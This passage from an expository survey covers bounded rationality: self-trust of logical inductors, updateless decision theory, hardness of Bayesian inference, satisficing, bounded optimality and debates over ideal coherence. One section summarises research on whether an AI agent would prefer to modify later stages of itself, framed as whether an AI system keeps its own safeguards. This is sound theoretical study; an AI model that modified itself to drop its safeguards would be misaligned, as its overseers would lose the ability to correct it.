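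where ≳ means that the left side is at least as large as the right side, apart from an error that tends to zero. Suppose the inductor now gives φ_n a credence of 0.2, but thinks there is a 10% chance that it will later be clearly above 95% confident. About 0.095 or more of its current credence in φ_n must then belong to the cases where it becomes confident.

A related theorem covers quantities between 0 and 1 that can be listed efficiently. If the inductor supposes that its later estimate of such a quantity will be above 0.7, its current estimate under that supposition is roughly the later estimate it expects, which is at least 0.7. This is close to Total Trust. Total Trust makes an agent prefer its expert's decisions, but Dorst and colleagues' proof of this assumes coherent probabilities over finitely many worlds, so the preference does not follow automatically for an inductor.

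### How far the trust extends

Like the inductor's other guarantees, these hold only in the limit and for efficiently listed sequences, so they do not cover tomorrow's credence in one particular conjecture. The self-trust theorem is also weak for later beliefs that the agent thinks it is very unlikely to hold. If the agent assigns a one-in-a-million chance to becoming confident of φ_n, both sides of the inequality may be smaller than the error.

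The later credence P_f(n)(φ_n) is also defined mathematically, as the output of the same algorithm on a later day. The theorem does not cover a computer that breaks down, loses its memory or runs a different program, so the problems of drugs and forgetting remain. It also does not cover a successor with a different design, because the trader who enforced the agreement between present and expected later prices had to complete the trade in the inductor's own market and cannot do this at another forecaster's prices. An inductor can learn to trust a different program that efficiently lists theorems, as Hardy learned to trust Ramanujan, but a newly designed successor has no track record to learn from.

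An agent may also trust its later beliefs but not its later decisions. In a problem called counterfactual mugging, a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, the predictor gives the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid after heads. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth $45 on average. Once the agent has seen heads, paying is a loss, so an agent that acts on its updated credences will refuse. Its later belief that the coin landed heads is accurate, but before the toss it would have wanted to bind itself to pay. Dorst and colleagues' theorem does not cover this case, because it assumes that an option's payoff in each world does not depend on how the agent would have chosen in another.

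In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) study trust in this wider sense. One stage of an agent trusts another if it would not prefer to modify that other stage when given the opportunity. Part of their aim is to establish whether an AI system would keep its own safeguards. They work with updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai introduced in 2009. It evaluates actions by the agent's prior instead of its updated credences, so it recommends paying the $10.

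In one version of the theory, the agent chooses its responses to all possible observations at once. Demski and colleagues prove that such an agent never strictly prefers to modify itself if payoffs depend only on its outward behaviour, because it could always choose the same behaviour without the modification. They find this unsatisfying, since a single calculation settles everything and leaves no later decision for the agent to trust. They want results that satisfy Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff's Vingean Principle, which says that an agent should be able to trust a later self whose choices it cannot predict.

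The other version chooses each action separately, so its choices can conflict. Suppose an agent will press a button twice, and receives $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for red both times and nothing otherwise. If it expects its other choice to be red, it will press red, although two greens would pay more. This could give it a reason to modify itself. Demski and colleagues assume that no such conflicts occur, and allow each modification to change the response to only one observation. With further assumptions, they prove that the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself, even if it does not know which actions it will later take.

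One further assumption is that the agent expects its later choice to turn out at least as well as it would expect if it already knew the best choice. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good one's next chess move will be before knowing what the move is, and concede that the assumption almost violates the Vingean Principle. This is a serious gap for a limited agent, because such an agent is unsure whether its later reasoning will find a good move.

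Logical induction fits poorly with updateless decisions, though it seems a natural way to fill the gap. An updateless agent acts on its earliest credences, and a logical inductor's earliest credences can be almost anything. Demski and colleagues would like the agent to act as if it had updated on its later reasoning whenever that is an advantage, but it is unclear what would count as an observation when an agent has only been thinking. They suggest treating the agent's whole set of credences as the observation. But on any day an inductor has probabilities for only finitely many sentences, and a sentence listing all those probabilities is far longer than any of those sentences, so the inductor has no credence in it yet. Sam Eisenstat has proposed a modified inductor that also has coherent credences in such long sentences. Demski and colleagues conjecture, but have not yet proved, that this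 modification and some further conditions would lead to a more realistic theorem about trust.

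## Deciding when thinking is worth its cost

An agent that trusts its later beliefs still has to decide whether to wait for them. Thinking longer may improve a choice, but it takes time and effort, and an algorithm that would settle the question may need far more time than the agent has.

### Questions that take too long to answer

A Bayesian network lets an agent avoid storing a quadrillion numbers for its credences about fifty propositions by recording only how each proposition depends on those that bear directly on it. In an example from *Bounded Rationality*, warm weather makes it more likely that a window is open and that there are people on the street. Once the agent knows whether it is warm, the open window is no further evidence about the people. The agent then needs five numbers instead of seven to fix its credences in every combination of the three propositions. If each of fifty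 propositions depends directly on at most two others, 200 numbers are enough.

The credences are then easy to store but may be hard to calculate with. Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that exact inference in Bayesian networks is NP-hard. This means that a polynomial-time method for it would yield one for every problem in NP, the class of yes-or-no problems for which a program can check a proposed solution in polynomial time.

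A logical formula such as "(A or B) and (not-A or C)" shows why. We can build a network in which a fair coin sets each variable and a final node is true exactly when the formula is. Four of the eight assignments make this formula true, so the final node is true with probability 1/2. For any formula, this probability is above zero exactly when some assignment makes the formula true. Deciding whether such an assignment exists is the satisfiability problem, which is itself NP-hard.

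Rough answers are no easier to get in the worst case, as Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved in 1993. Suppose a fast algorithm could estimate any conditional probability in a network with an error below 1/2, which is barely better than always saying 50%. An agent could use it to solve the satisfiability problem:

1. Supposing that the formula is true, estimate the probability that A is true.
2. If the estimate is at least 1/2, the real probability is above zero, so some solution makes A true. Fix A as true. Otherwise, fix A as false.
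3. Do the same for each remaining variable, supposing also the values already fixed.

This finds a solution to the formula if one exists, and if none exists, the agent will discover that when it checks the result. Bayesian Programming's *Computational complexity of Bayesian inference*, which cites both proofs, concludes that the only option is to simplify the problem.

The proofs rule out fast inference only if P differs from NP, meaning that some problem in NP has no polynomial-time algorithm. This is still an open question. In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity blog, 2026), Lance Fortnow adds that the answer may matter less in practice than one would expect. P could equal NP but the algorithm that shows it could be too slow to use, or the two could differ while existing programs work well on the cases people care about.

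Until recently, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that a standard form of the satisfiability problem takes exponential time, also supported the claim that inference is slow. OpenAI refuted the hypothesis in October 2026, as Computational Complexity reported that week. Little has changed for an agent with a real computer, because Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the new algorithm tries every possibility on any input with fewer than 2^131,071 variables and clauses.

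#### Choosing without calculating the probabilities

An agent may not need exact probabilities to choose well. *On the Complexity of Bayesian Signal Processing* (Liu, 2026) studies agents who know how a signal came about but have not calculated how probable it was. An investor, for example, may understand how a company's condition, its accounts and its auditors produce a published report. Suppose the investor can choose between a sure 10 and a gamble that pays 18 if the company is sound and 0 otherwise. Before the investor reads the report, the company is equally likely to be sound or unsound.

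Liu proves that if P differs from PP, no polynomial-time method makes the best choice after every report from every such process, unless one option is best whatever the company's condition. (PP is a class that includes the problem of deciding whether most assignments make a formula true.) An investor who ignores the report and always takes the 10 gets at least 10/18, or about 56%, of the best available expected payoff. If P differs from NP, no deterministic polynomial-time method can guarantee any larger share after every report, even when only two reports are possible.

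One shortcut is to simulate the process many times for sound and unsound companies and compare how often each produces the report, but this fails if the report is so rare that it never turns up. If the investor needs to do well only on average, and the number of possible reports is limited, Liu shows that simulation can get arbitrarily close to the best average payoff. If the range of reports is unlimited, then under another standard assumption, efficient methods again cannot guarantee the investor more than they would get by ignoring the reports.

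All these results concern the worst case. The proofs use processes that hide the answer to a logic puzzle in the signal, and few companies produce reports that way. But an agent that succeeds on ordinary reports can't conclude that it would succeed on every report.

The philosopher Gilbert Harman argued in 1986 that people cannot make much use of probabilities, because updating a large body of beliefs becomes unmanageable. Greco (2025), in *Humility and Complexity*, replies that they can pick out a small set of possibilities that matter to the decision, then apply probability theory only to those. Such an agent assigns no probability to most hypotheses, so it can't learn that one of them is true without building a new model that includes it. Greco accepts this, and thinks much of what we call open-mindedness lies in choosing and revising the model, a stage that is hard to formalise.

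### Good enough

Simon proposed satisficing as an alternative to finding the best option. A satisficer searches until they find an option that meets a preset standard, called an aspiration level. Suppose someone is looking for a flat, each flat's value to them is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, and each viewing costs 2.

| Aspiration level | Average number of viewings | Average value of the flat taken | Value minus cost of viewings |
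|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2 | 75 | 71 |
| 70 | 3.3 | 85 | 78.3 |
| 80 | 5 | 90 | 80 |
| 95 | 20 | 97.5 | 57.5 |

The best level at which to stop searching is 80. Someone who already has a flat worth 80 has a 20% chance of finding a better one at the next viewing, by 10 on average, so the expected gain is 2, which equals the cost of the viewing. Calculating the best level requires knowing how the values are spread, but a person who settles on 70 from experience loses very little, which is a large part of satisficing's appeal.

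In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, Russell and Subramanian acknowledge that researchers could calculate the best aspiration level for some problems. They object that this work varied only the aspiration level, kept the searcher's design fixed, and produced no general account of how limited agents should reason.

Simon also distinguished two kinds of rationality. A choice is substantively rational if it suits the agent's goals and circumstances, and procedurally rational if it results from appropriate deliberation. Expected utility theory is about substantive rationality, since it specifies which act is best but not how to find it. *Bounded Rationality* borrows an example from the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer, in which a player catches a ball by moving so that the angle to it stays within a certain range. This gets the player to the right place with far less work than computing the ball's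 path, which would also succeed.

### What a computation is worth

In 1971, I. J. Good proposed type II rationality, "the maximization of expected utility taking into account deliberation costs". Ordinary, or type I, rationality leaves out those costs.

Suppose an agent again has to choose between a sure 10 and a gamble worth 18 or 0, but the outcome now depends on a calculation that it has not done. It gives the two outcomes equal credence. The gamble is therefore worth 9, and without thinking further the agent should take the 10. If it does the calculation, half the time it will find that the gamble pays 18 and take it, and half the time it will find that the gamble pays nothing and take the 10. Its expected payoff rises to

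0.5 × 18 + 0.5 × 10 = 14.

The calculation is worth 4, so the agent should do it if it costs less than 4.

A faster method might give the right answer only 80% of the time, whichever outcome is correct. If it predicts 18, the gamble is worth 0.8 × 18, or 14.4, and the agent takes it. Otherwise the agent takes the 10. The agent's expected payoff is 12.2, which is 2.2 more than taking the 10 without thinking, so the method is worth 2.2. A method that is right less than about 55.6% of the time is worth nothing, because thinking has value only if it could change the choice, and here the agent would take the 10 whatever the result.

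The agent's credence of 1/2 in each outcome is provisional, since arithmetic already determines which one is correct. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) criticises theories that assign probabilities to the results of unfinished computations, because estimates made in limited time cannot obey the standard axioms. The criticism is correct about the standard axioms, but the calculation above does not depend on them. It requires only coherent credences in the two cases the agent has not ruled out, which Hacking's weaker rule allows.

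### Deciding how to decide

Working out whether a calculation is worth doing also takes effort. Suppose a calculation's benefit is worth 4 units of effort, and the agent thinks it equally likely to take 2 units or 8. The expected effort is 5, so the agent should not start. But if it could find out the effort beforehand, it would do the calculation when it took 2 units, for a gain of 2. Since this happens half the time, finding out is worth 1 unit on average. To decide whether to find out, the agent needs to know how much effort that would take, and so on without end.

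In this example, the amount at stake falls from 4 to 1 after one step, which suggests that the agent could safely stop there, but the amount doesn't always fall this way. Suppose the gamble pays 18 if two separate calculations give the same answer, and nothing otherwise. Each answer is equally likely to be yes or no. Either calculation alone is worth nothing, because it leaves the chance of winning at one half, but the two together are worth 4. If each costs 1, an agent that evaluates calculations one at a time will do neither. An agent that evaluates pairs will do both and gain 2, but it has many more pairs to evaluate than single calculations.

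Greco retells a story by Daniel Dennett about a robot whose spare battery is in a room with a time bomb. The robot's designers have taught it to ignore irrelevant consequences of its plans. It sits outside the room, adding one irrelevant consequence after another to a list of things to ignore, until the bomb goes off.

In his 1991 paper *How to Decide How to Decide How to...*, the economist Barton Lipman treated each level of the regress as a further choice. He showed that, under certain conditions, the levels converge on a single set of options that already includes the ways of choosing among them. An economist can then model a limited agent as choosing the best option in this set, given how the agent perceives it. This makes the regress mathematically harmless, but it doesn't give the agent a way to work through infinitely many levels in the time available.

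Type II rationality has the same difficulty. In Good's chess example, the player should examine the lines of play that lead to the best move it could find in the time allowed. Russell and Subramanian point out that identifying those lines may be harder than choosing a move. Good suggested a fairly simple rule for deciding which lines to examine, but Russell and Subramanian consider it far from optimal and don't see how an agent that has to optimise each decision separately could justify using such a rule.

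### Bounded optimality

Russell and Subramanian's answer is to evaluate the agent's program instead of its individual decisions. An agent is boundedly optimal if it runs the best program that its machine can run in the environments it may face:

l_opt = the program l in L_M that maximises V(l, M, E).

Here M is the machine, L_M is the set of all programs it can run, and E is a set of possible environments with a probability for each. V is the expected utility of running a program l on M in one of these environments. Thinking time needs no separate penalty, because anything that goes wrong while the program thinks already lowers V. For example, a chess program that always finds the perfect move but runs out of time has a low V.

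One example is a machine that sorts letters and has to route each one before the next arrives. Suppose it has three methods of reading an address. Method A takes 2 seconds and has an expected reward of 0.2, B takes 5 seconds and has an expected reward of 0.5, and C takes 7 seconds and has an expected reward of 0.7. When time runs out, the machine uses the best result it has.

| Program | Next letter arrives after 6 seconds | Next letter arrives at a random time within 10 seconds | No deadline, but each second costs 0.05 |
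|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.16 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| C | 0 | 0.21 | 0.35 |
| A, then B, then C | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0 |

With a random deadline, the last program finishes A if the letter takes at least 2 seconds to arrive, and also finishes B if it takes at least 7. Its value is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5, or 0.25. Russell and Subramanian prove that with a known deadline, the best program runs only the method with the highest reward among those that finish in time. If each second of computation reduces the reward by a fixed amount, the best program runs the method with the highest reward after that reduction.

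The sorter does not have to decide how long to think about each letter, because its designer made that decision once. The regress of thinking about how long to think stops because the standard applies to the program, which can be the best one even if nobody has worked out why.

But the standard of running the best program doesn't help an agent decide whether to do a calculation unless the agent knows which program is best. A machine with eight megabytes of memory can hold 2^67,108,864 different programs. At least one of them must play chess as well as or better than all the others under tournament rules, but Russell and Subramanian don't identify it. They would say that the theory is for designers, who do control which program an agent runs. But designers also have limited time to search for the best one.

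The best program also depends heavily on E. If E contains only an environment in which someone asks whether 999,985,999,949 is prime, the best program prints "composite" without doing any arithmetic. Someone who did not know the answer could have chosen that program only by luck. To avoid this, E has to include many different questions, with probabilities that reflect the designer's uncertainty. Those probabilities are working credences about arithmetic, and the definition of bounded optimality takes them as given.

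### Deciding from a few samples

Psychologists apply a similar idea to people, called resource-rational analysis. They work out how best to use a mind's limited computing resources for some task and compare the result with what people do. Behaviour that looks like a mistake may be a good use of limited time.

People often seem to decide after imagining only one or a few possible outcomes. Imagining an outcome amounts to drawing a sample from a probability distribution, which can be easier than calculating with the distribution. Princeton LIPS's *Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks* notes that, under reasonable assumptions, a program can sample efficiently from some distributions whose probabilities it cannot compute efficiently.

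In *One and Done?* (2014), Edward Vul and colleagues analysed mathematically how many samples someone should draw if each takes time. A simple case shows how the answer can be one. Suppose a person makes many choices between two options. The probability that the first is better varies from choice to choice and is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The probability that a sample favours an option equals the probability that the option is better, and the person takes the option that most samples favour. A sample takes one second and acting on the choice takes ten.

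| Samples per choice | Correct choices | Correct choices per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66.7% | 218 |
| 3 | 70.0% | 194 |
| 5 | 71.4% | 171 |
| 101 | 74.8% | 24 |

Even someone who knew the exact probabilities would be right only 75% of the time, so one sample already gives most of the achievable accuracy. Taking three samples is better than taking one only if acting takes more than 39 times as long as drawing a sample. Vul and colleagues concluded that making many quick decisions from very few samples may be the best strategy in the long run.

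This depends on mistakes doing little harm. In the table, a wrong choice wastes only the time it took. Someone deciding whether to have an operation can't make up for a mistake by deciding quickly about something else, so they should think for longer.

### When other players also pay to think

*Algorithmic Rationality* (Halpern and Pass, 2014) extends the cost of computation to games. Each player chooses a Turing machine to play for it, and the player's utility depends on both the moves and the complexity of the machines. Complexity can represent running time, memory, program length or the effort of switching to a new strategy.

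In their opening example, a single player receives a large odd number and can say "prime", say "composite" or pass. A correct answer earns $2, a wrong one costs $1,000, and passing earns $1. Under standard game theory, the player should compute the answer, however large the number. But a correct answer earns only $1 more than passing, so computing it is worthwhile only if it costs less than $1. Guessing is worthwhile only if the player is more than 99.9% sure. About one in 35 odd numbers just above 2^100 is prime, so always guessing "composite" would be right 97% of the time but still lose an average of about $27 per number.

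In games with more than one player, penalising computation can remove the equilibrium. In rock-paper-scissors, the only Nash equilibrium is for both players to choose each move a third of the time. Suppose a win is worth 1 and a loss −1, and that a machine has a penalty of 1 if it always plays the same move and 2 if it randomises. Whatever the opponent does, some fixed move does at least as well as randomising and has a smaller penalty, so neither player will randomise. But if both play fixed moves, at least one could do better by switching to another move. The players with a reflective oracle avoided this problem because they could randomise without a penalty. Halpern and Pass prove that, under natural conditions, removing the penalty for randomising is enough to guarantee an equilibrium.

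They also use costs to explain why people cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma that lasts a fixed number of rounds. In theory, both players should defect in the last round, when nobody can retaliate, so they have nothing to lose by defecting in the round before, and so on back to the start. But in experiments, people often cooperate. Suppose each player gets 3 when both cooperate, and a lone defector gets 5. Against tit-for-tat, the best alternative is to cooperate until the last round and then defect, which gains 2 but requires keeping count of the rounds. If a player values each round 5% less than the one before, a gain of 2 after 100 rounds is worth only about 0.01 at the start. Even a tiny cost of memory is then enough to make tit-for-tat an equilibrium.

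This explanation is more natural than many, but the same approach can explain almost anything. Halpern and Pass acknowledge that a high enough cost of switching makes any computable strategy an equilibrium. They respond that people do stick with strategies they know to be imperfect because changing is a nuisance. That is true, but testing such an explanation would require measuring the cost separately from the behaviour it is supposed to explain.

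Their theory also does not resolve the regress. Running a machine lowers a player's utility, but finding out which machine is best does not. Halpern and Pass consider this appropriate for players with enough experience to know how the machines perform, which raises the question of how a player could acquire that experience.

### Testing methods that promise more

Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, describe agents that learn which methods to follow by trying them. The agent faces an endless series of decisions. Each time, it chooses an option, estimates its reward on a scale from 0 to 1, and then sees the reward for that option only. It also has a list of hypotheses, which are methods that run within a given time limit. Each hypothesis recommends an option and promises a reward. The agent is rational in their sense if it meets two conditions:

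- **No overestimation.** In the long run, its estimates do not exceed its rewards on average.
- **Coverage.** If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate, the agent must keep testing it by following its recommendations. The agent may go on rejecting the hypothesis only if the rewards in these tests fall short of the promises by a total that grows without limit.

Suppose each decision is between a sure 0.6 and a bet that pays the value, 0 or 1, of some remote binary digit of pi. Following the hypothesis "take the 0.6 and expect 0.6" always yields the predicted reward, so the agent can reject it only finitely often. After that, the agent's estimates are at least 0.6, and because it may not overestimate, its rewards must also average at least 0.6. An agent that cannot predict the digits better than chance must therefore take the sure 0.6 almost every time.

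Oesterheld and colleagues construct such an agent with an auction. The hypotheses bid for control of each decision, and none can bid more than it owns. The winner pays its bid and receives the reward. Suppose a rival hypothesis always recommends the bet on pi and promises a reward of 0.9. It has to bid more than 0.6 to win but gets back only 0.5 on average, so it soon runs out of money. To keep any hypothesis from being shut out permanently, the agent gives each one a small allowance, which shrinks over time but adds up to an unlimited total. Under one of their schedules, a rival that is second on the list receives about 3.6 over the first million rounds. It loses at least 0.1 on average each time it wins, so it can expect to control at most about 36 of those rounds.

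The criterion also covers a choice that no logically omniscient agent can handle consistently. The agent can take a certain reward of 0.5, or an option that gives a reward of 1 if the agent's own program chooses the 0.5 here and 0 otherwise. If the agent knew that it would take the 0.5, the other option would look better, but if it took that option, it would get nothing. An agent that meets the criterion learns to take the 0.5 nearly always, because it got nothing each time it tried the other option.

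The theory does not penalize thinking, but one can add a penalty by making "calculate first" one of the options and subtracting the penalty from its reward. Suppose the agent repeatedly faces gambles like the one worth 18 or 0, with rewards scaled to fit between 0 and 1, and the penalty for calculating is 3. A hypothesis that recommends calculating first can promise and deliver nearly 11 on average, compared with 10 for taking the sure reward. If the outcomes look random to efficient methods, the agent's average reward must eventually reach at least 11. The agent compares the rewards of whole methods, so it does not have to work out what a calculation is worth, or what working that out is worth.

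Oesterheld and colleagues point out that their agent can be built for any computable list of efficient hypotheses, whereas a boundedly optimal program is generally hard to design. But their agent needs slightly more time than the hypotheses it tests, and like a logical inductor, it has to behave sensibly only in the long run. They also maintain that no theory could specify how an agent should best spend ten hours of computing on an arbitrary problem, or at what odds it should bet on Goldbach's conjecture. An agent that faces the gamble only once has no earlier tests to go by, and the criterion allows it to calculate first, take the 10 or gamble without calculating.

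## Whether the ideal sets the standard for limited reasoners

An agent can use its thinking time as well as possible and still end up with incoherent credences. Philosophers disagree about whether rationality requires coherence of such an agent.

### The argument from "ought implies can"

Many people accept that "ought" implies "can". Nobody has a duty to lift a five-ton boulder, for example. The same principle gives a short argument about belief:

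1. Rationality requires only what an agent can do.
2. No limited agent can have fully coherent credences.
3. Therefore, rationality does not require a limited agent to have fully coherent credences.

Cherniak (1988), in *Undebuggability and Cognitive Science*, calculated how many beliefs a computer could check for consistency using a truth table, which has a line for every combination of true and false. Cherniak imagined a computer that checks each line in the time light takes to cross a proton, or about 3 × 10^23 lines a second. In 20 billion years, which is longer than the universe has existed, it would check just under 2 × 10^41 lines, enough for 137 independent beliefs but not 138. If the universe is 13.8 billion years old and a proton is 1.7 times as wide as Cherniak assumed, as more recent measurements suggest, the limit only falls to 135, because each extra belief doubles the table.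 Cherniak estimated that an adult's mind stores about three million items, including words, facts, memories and skills.

The calculation rules out truth tables, but an agent could use a better method. Checking consistency is the satisfiability problem again, which existing programs often solve quickly.

Another of Cherniak's points supports the second premise better. A perfect reasoner would have to recognise everything that follows from its beliefs in first-order logic, the standard logic of "all" and "some". Alonzo Church proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this. Program D gave a similar result for credences about arithmetic. So the premise is true of any computable agent that has credences about all of arithmetic, however fast it is.

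Gilbert Harman added in 1986 that an agent often has good reason not to draw conclusions it could easily draw. Someone who believes that it is raining could endlessly infer sentences such as "it is raining or the Moon is made of cheese" and "it is raining or seven is even". Harman thought that people should avoid cluttering their minds with such trivialities, which use up time and memory. This is a good objection to requiring an agent to have a credence in every consequence of its beliefs, but a weaker one to requiring that the credences it does have fit together. Someone with a credence of 0.9 in rain makes no mistake by never considering whether it is raining or the Moon is made of cheese, but if they do consider it and give it a credence of 0.7, they make a mistake that they could easily correct.

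### Which limits count as an excuse

In *Why Ideal Epistemology?*, Carr (2022) defends the ideal by distinguishing two uses of "ought". What someone can do depends on which facts we hold fixed. In Carr's example, Kerry ought to return her library books by six o'clock. But given that it is 5:40 and she is an hour away, she ought to return them tomorrow and pay the fine. Both statements are true, and both are based on the library's rules. Similarly, an agent ought to have coherent credences, but given that it cannot work out every consequence of its beliefs, it ought to do the best it can. The premise that rationality requires only what an agent can do is true only of the second "ought", which holds the agent's limits fixed.

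This saves the ideal from the argument, but it may leave the ideal without much use. By the ideal standard, everyone is irrational, including both the careful scientist and the conspiracy theorist. Carr answers that only the ideal standard avoids arbitrary choices. A theory for limited agents has to decide which limits excuse a failure. People usually accept slow thinking and a small memory as excuses, but not wishful thinking or an inflated opinion of one's own driving. Carr considers two ways to justify this division:

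- **The limits that excuse are universal.** But many biases are just as widespread as limited memory.
- **People can improve only in the areas where they have no excuse.** But people can also improve their memory and their deductive skills with practice.

Carr concludes that people draw the line by convention, or draw it differently in different contexts, and that they could have drawn it elsewhere.

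Convention may also affect which inferences people accept. Suppose someone infers Lagrange's theorem, that every whole number is the sum of four squares (7 is 4 + 1 + 1 + 1), directly from the basic axioms of arithmetic. The inference is valid, so it can never lead from truths to a falsehood, but most people would call the belief a lucky guess. Carr borrows an explanation from the philosopher Sinan Dogramaci. People learn a lot from one another's testimony, so it helps if a community shares a small set of rules that its members can follow and check. Many small sets would work equally well, so the choice among them is arbitrary. Ideal reasoners can use every valid rule, so they don't have to choose a small set.

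Thorstad (2023), in *Why bounded rationality (in epistemology)?*, replies that the limits that count are those of an agent's cognitive architecture, meaning the features of its mind that stay the same over time and across tasks. The capacity of someone's working memory is part of their architecture, but the beliefs it currently holds are not. This criterion sorts Carr's examples as most people would. Processing speed and storage space are architectural, so they count as excuses. Delusional reasoning does not, because the same mind could replace it with a better process. Neither does an inflated opinion of one's driving, which results from a similarly replaceable process. Thorstad does not claim that the line is perfectly sharp, but points out that people also distinguish culpable from innocent ignorance without a sharp line.

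Thorstad also denies that theories for limited agents have to rely on convention. Such a theory could require an agent to be as accurate as its architecture allows, whatever its community thinks. If one person can think longer and harder than another, it may be rational for that person to do so.

This is a good answer for the clear cases, but a bias such as overconfidence is harder to classify. It may last a lifetime and affect every subject, so it seems to fit the definition of architecture. Thorstad could say that an overconfident person can still use a less biased method, such as keeping a record of past forecasts. But that reply relies on what the person could have done instead, and Carr would ask which facts about the person to hold fixed when deciding what they could have done.

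Thorstad is inclined to think there is only one kind of rationality, which takes limits into account, but the reply to Carr does not depend on this. Carr thinks a theory of limited reasoning needs the ideal as a part. *Accuracy* can explain some of what the ideal contributes, since a theory could aim at true beliefs without first describing a perfect believer. On the other side, *Robustness and the Distinctive Properties of Epistemic Ideals* (2026) argues that even someone who wants robust norms can't study only ideal agents, because results about them may fail in other settings. For example, any two universal mixtures are expected to converge, but Neth's dilemma shows that their computable approximations need not.

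### What some computer could do

In a 2026 article, Lopez-Wild looks for a position between Carr's and Thorstad's. Careful planners fail by Carr's ideal, as do people who plan their lives by horoscopes. On Thorstad's view, whether an agent should obey the probability axioms depends on its abilities, so there is no general answer. The only limit Lopez-Wild holds fixed is that no real agent can compute more than a Turing machine can. The resulting principle is "if no computable agent can do it, then they ought not", meaning that agents have no obligation to do it, not that they must avoid it. The same limit applies to a person, a laptop and a dog, so the standard does not vary with the agent. Lopez-Wild's theorem about countable additivity applies this principle.

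Lopez-Wild acknowledges the obvious objection that the principle ignores time and memory. Given enough time, a Turing machine could check 138 beliefs with a truth table or find the 10^100th digit of pi, so the principle excuses nobody from doing either. One can defend it as a first step, because no real agent can do what no Turing machine can do, and a further theory can add other excuses. But that theory would then have to provide most of the excuses that real agents need.

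The principle also gives odd results for single questions. As with program Q, the ideal credence in any one statement of arithmetic is trivially computable, so a computable agent could have it, but no computable agent could have the ideal credence in every statement. Unless the principle applies to general methods rather than single answers, it excuses an agent for failing to get every statement right but does not excuse any particular error.

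### Why closer may be better

An ideal could also guide agents who can only approach it. In *Unsettled Thoughts*, Staffel (2019) argues that, with a suitable measure of distance, reducing incoherence makes credences more accurate in every possible world. Konek's *Degrees of incoherence, Dutch bookability & guidance value* states the result more carefully. Any incoherent credences can be moved towards coherence in some way that is certain to make them more accurate and to reduce the agent's exposure to Dutch books. Konek thinks Staffel's argument needs a small adjustment to show that such a move also makes credences a better guide to action.

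The words "some way" matter because an agent can restore coherence in more than one way. If it has a credence of 0.8 in a claim and 0.4 in its negation, which sum to 1.2, it can lower either credence or both. In the table below, inaccuracy is again the sum of the squared differences between the credences and the truth.

| Repair | Credence in the claim | Credence in its negation | Inaccuracy if the claim is true | Inaccuracy if it is false |
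|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| Lower both by 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.18 | 0.98 |
| Divide both by 1.2 | 0.667 | 0.333 | 0.22 | 0.89 |
| Lower only the negation | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.08 | 1.28 |
| Lower only the claim | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.32 | 0.72 |

Lowering both credences by 0.1 gives the nearest coherent pair and makes the credences more accurate whether the claim is true or false. Going only halfway, to 0.75 and 0.35, also improves accuracy in both cases. The other three repairs each make the credences less accurate in one of the two cases. One of these is dividing by the total, which looks like the most natural way to make the credences sum to 1. Among coherent pairs, only those with a credence in the claim between about 0.684 and 0.707 are more accurate than the original pair in both cases.

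All four repairs do equally well at preventing a certain betting loss. The original agent would pay $120 for two bets that together return $100, so it would be certain to lose $20. Each of the four repairs reduces this loss to zero, while the half-way repair reduces it to $10.

An agent with evidence about the claim may have reason to choose a different repair. Suppose that claims like this one, with the same evidence, are true 80% of the time. The original credences have an expected inaccuracy of 0.8 × 0.20 + 0.2 × 1.00, or 0.36. Lowering both by 0.1 reduces this to 0.34, and lowering only the credence in the negation, by 0.2, reduces it to 0.32, the lowest possible. Lowering only the credence in the claim, by 0.2, raises it to 0.40. This last repair makes the agent's credences coherent but less accurate in expectation, because coherence does not require credences to fit the evidence.

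The same problem arises if an agent can change only one of its credences. Daoust's *The Comparison Problem for Approximating Epistemic Ideals* describes an agent stuck at a credence of 0.6 in a claim when the evidence supports 0.5. The agent could become coherent by giving the negation 0.4, but its expected inaccuracy would be 0.52, compared with 0.51 if it gave the negation 0.5. Satisfying more of the ideal's requirements can therefore take an agent further from the ideal credences, and in this case it is better to be closer to them.

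Repairing incoherence also takes effort. *Accuracy and Coherence* argues that, after a point, changes in how people think that make their judgements more accurate often also make them less coherent. This is compatible with Staffel's result, which compares sets of credences without counting the effort of moving from one to another. An agent with a million credences may learn more by investigating a new question than by checking its existing credences against one another.

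An agent that leaves some of its credences incoherent needs a rule for learning from evidence. De Bona and Staffel (2021), in *Updating Incoherent Credences*, point out that conditionalization is not defined for such an agent. For example, if it has a credence of 0.4 in E but 0.5 in "A and E", the usual formula gives A a new credence of 0.5/0.4, or 1.25. They extend the Dutch book argument for conditionalization to find a property that good updating plans should have, whether or not the agent starts out coherent.

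#### Claims that logic has already settled

*Settling the Unsettled* asks whether a credence of 0.5 in an unproven theorem is irrational, which is a harder case for Staffel's approach. The ideal credence is 1, so 0.6 would be closer. But distance from the ideal is a poor measure of how well someone has reasoned. In the search for factors of 999,985,999,949, for example, good reasoning moved the agent further from the ideal credence for most of the search.

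The agent with credences of 0.8 and 0.4 can see that they sum to more than 1, and can adjust them in a way that helps whatever the truth is. An agent with credences of 0.3 in "prime" and 0.7 in "composite" can see no such mistake, because they sum to 1. Only one of the two answers is logically possible, so moving towards coherence means moving towards the correct answer, which the agent does not know. Staffel's result is still true of this agent, who cannot use it to decide which way to move.

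### Agents with no ideal counterpart

Measuring how far an agent is from the ideal requires comparing it with an ideal agent that has the same evidence. Someone who did not see how a coin landed is not irrational for having a different credence from someone who did. Daoust argues that some agents have no ideal counterpart with the same evidence, because part of their evidence is that they are not ideal.

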